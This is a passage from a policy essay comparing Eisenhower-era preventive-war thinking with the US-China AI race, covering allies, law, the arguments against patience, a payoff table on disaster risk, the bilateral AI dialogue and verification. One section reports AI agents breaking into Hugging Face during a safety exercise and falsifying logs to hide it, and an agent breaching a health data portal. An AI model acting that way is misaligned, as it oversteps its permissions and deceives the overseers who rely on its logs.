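The Eisenhower administration needed its allies' airfields, but it made its atomic bombs at home. The American lead in AI depends on foreign factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, within easy range of Chinese missiles. South Korean companies supply much of the memory in AI hardware, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

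If the United States attacked Chinese data centres and China responded against Taiwan, the United States could lose access to the chips that gave it its lead. A war in 1954 would have exposed allied cities to Soviet attack, but it would not have cut off American bomb production in the same way. American aircraft would probably also need bases in Japan for a sustained conventional attack, so Japan would face retaliation for a war it had not chosen.

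Washington needs less help with other measures. It can require licences for American chips without asking anyone and carry out covert sabotage without telling its allies. But it cannot keep chipmaking machines out of China without the Dutch and Japanese governments. The countries that host data centres have their own interests. Singapore and Malaysia earn money from renting out computing power and have no obvious reason to give up Chinese customers.

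Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres overseas, according to Global Times. This is hard to reconcile with the rule his administration had announced four days earlier, which favoured American companies abroad. If he means it, other countries will have less to gain from supporting the American lead. The need for allies is therefore a stronger argument against an open attack than it was in 1954, but a weak one against secret sabotage.

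### Morality and law

The American offensive planned for 1955 would have killed about 60 million people. An attack on a data centre at night might kill a few guards and technicians, and a cyberattack might kill nobody. Ridgway's and Brodie's objection to mass slaughter does not apply to such attacks.

Such an attack could still hurt many civilians. Iran's strikes disrupted banks, businesses and consumer services in the Emirates and the wider region, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Hospitals and emergency services also use commercial data centres. An attacker could reduce this harm by hitting only sites that train AI models, if it knew which sites those were.

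The legal objection does not depend on the number of deaths. A rival's unfinished AI model is not an armed attack, so missile strikes on Chinese data centres would clearly break the UN Charter's ban on force. Lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force, but one that wrecks power or cooling equipment is easier to classify as force than one that only corrupts data.

Eisenhower would probably have taken this objection seriously, since he refused to be the aggressor even in a small attack on China in 1955. Precedent is also a practical concern for the United States, because it has the most data centres. If it claimed a right to bomb AI projects that might become dangerous, China could claim the same right against American ones.

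The moral argument against preventive war is weaker for a state that leads in AI than it was in 1954, because most people found the mass killing decisive, and a state with such a lead might be able to attack without it. The objection to aggression remains, but governments have often overridden it when they expected few deaths.

### Patience

Eisenhower could afford to wait because he expected American bombers to deter a Soviet attack even after the Soviet Union had caught up. Many people in Washington think that AI will not allow this kind of patience. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how three ideas spread among American officials after the release of ChatGPT in 2022: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Put together, they give an argument against waiting:

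1. The first country to build AGI uses it to speed up its own research, so its lead grows instead of shrinking.
2. It uses this lead to find its rival's missiles and submarines, disrupt their communications and shoot down whatever they launch.
3. The rival can no longer deter an attack, and it is too far behind to recover.

If this argument is right, there would be no period of stable parity like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a post on a personal blog, pimpale estimates that a country could undo its rival's nuclear deterrent two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI.

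Fearon's doubts about a reliable first strike are one reply to this. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions more generally whether an advantage would last. Its author, who worked with American technology companies in China for 35 years, has seen assumptions about technological dominance quickly prove wrong. That experience is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but earlier technologies did not help design their successors, so they may be a poor guide to AGI.

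The argument against patience is also much weaker for the United States, as the leader, than for China. If AI development accelerates sharply, the leader should make the decisive advance first and has no need to attack. If development stays gradual, the rival may catch up, but the advantage of being first is then probably too small to justify a war. The leader has a strong motive only if it expects a sudden, decisive advance and also expects the rival to make it first. CNAS considered this unusual case, a surprise Chinese breakthrough. A follower that expects a sudden, decisive advance would ordinarily expect the leader to make it first, so it has a stronger motive to attack.

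Even a leader in that position would gain only time from an attack. Destroying chips would delay the rival by perhaps a few years, and the rival would then resume its work with a better reason to hide it. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy follows the Cold War example instead. It would fail if a rival's AGI could disarm the United States, and nobody yet knows whether it could.

### What had no counterpart in 1954

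AI systems may act on their own in ways that endanger the people who build them, a risk that nobody in the Eisenhower administration worried about with Soviet hydrogen bombs. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither incident was close to a national disaster, but both involved agents from a leading company in the leading country.

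If building AI endangers the builder, both sides can have a reason to slow down. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, added such risks to a mathematical model of the AI race and concluded that they could create conditions for cooperation. A simpler example with invented numbers illustrates this. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back, and the table gives the results for the first state.

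| First state's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −15 |
| Race | 15 | −5 |

The first state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If each racing project has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster in which both states lose 100 points, each project adds 20 points to each state's expected loss.

| First state's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
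|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −35 |
| Race | −5 | −45 |

The first state now does better by holding back, whether or not its rival races, and neither state needs to trust the other's promises. In this example, that is true once the chance of disaster is above 15 percent. But it works only if both governments believe in the danger. When a rival races, the danger also raises what a state loses from 15 points to 35, so a state that believes in the danger has more reason to attack a rival that does not.

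Another difference is that private American companies now build the most advanced AI. The US government owned its atomic weapons in 1954 and knew how many there were, but it may not know what these companies' newest systems can do. An accident at one of the companies could also look like a deliberate act by the US government, whereas in 1954 only a military unit could have caused comparable alarm. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power network without orders, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered it.

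The two countries may also be racing for different things. RAND (2026) describes five related races, including the race to build AGI, the race to use AI in the armed forces and the race to adopt it across the economy. A country could build AGI first and still lose the other races. RAND adds that the value of AI will depend on how much benefit is left after accidents, misuse and disruption. Chan said that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only computing power and AGI mattered, but he doubted that this was so.

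American officers in 1954 knew which weapons they feared, namely hydrogen bombs and the aircraft to carry them. But an American president who attacked China's AI programme could find afterwards that he had chosen the wrong target. An attack on the largest Chinese data centres, for example, would do little to stop Chinese factories from using AI models that already exist.

### The US–China dialogue

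Talks between the American and Chinese governments are the main diplomatic alternative to preventive action. Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to continue a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Trump administration calls this a dialogue on "super intelligence", its term for AI in general.

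Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of the US-China AI dialogue in September, and the two governments confirmed 27 November for the next, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

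The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, said that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

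Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. In the Chinese account, given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI must always remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to define "major military action".

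These steps could stop an accident from turning into a war, as the Washington-Moscow hotline was meant to do after the Cuban crisis. They do not address the commitment problem, because neither side has promised to limit its AI capabilities. Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead. Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins." Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He said cooperation was harder because China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up.

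### Verification and slowing down together

Under an agreement to limit AI, each side would need a way to check on the other. One important measure is breakout time, the time a country would need to build a forbidden system after deciding to cheat. If breakout takes twelve months and inspectors visit every three months, other countries should have at least nine months to respond. If breakout takes two months, the cheating country could finish between visits.

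*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists unsolved problems in lengthening breakout times. Countries might dismantle data centres, chips or chip factories while others watched. But if AI systems could already automate AI research, breakout might be very quick even with few chips, so countries might have to delete their best systems and go back to weaker ones. Inspectors can count chips in a building far more easily than they can prove that nobody kept a copy of a deleted model. Secret improvements in training methods pose a similar problem because they reduce the number of chips a cheater needs.

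To avoid some of these difficulties, Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would leave their proposed standards for military AI to an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies rather than seek a universal treaty. They think companies would join because governments might pay more for approved products or shut other suppliers out of valuable markets. Mueller suggests that states could also reward rivals for restraint, for example by sharing technology, so that those rivals have more to lose by attacking. Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal used a similar incentive, though it did little to slow the growth of either arsenal.

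Support for slowing AI development is growing among some of the people closest to the work. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, a co-author of Superintelligence Strategy and now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over AI a thousand times smarter than people, and called on researchers to leave the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

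Trump has rejected this approach. He said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, although he also said "we have to be careful." By late November, neither government had announced a plan to slow development together. If they did, verification research could still matter, because an agreement that nobody could check would leave each side as afraid of the other as before.
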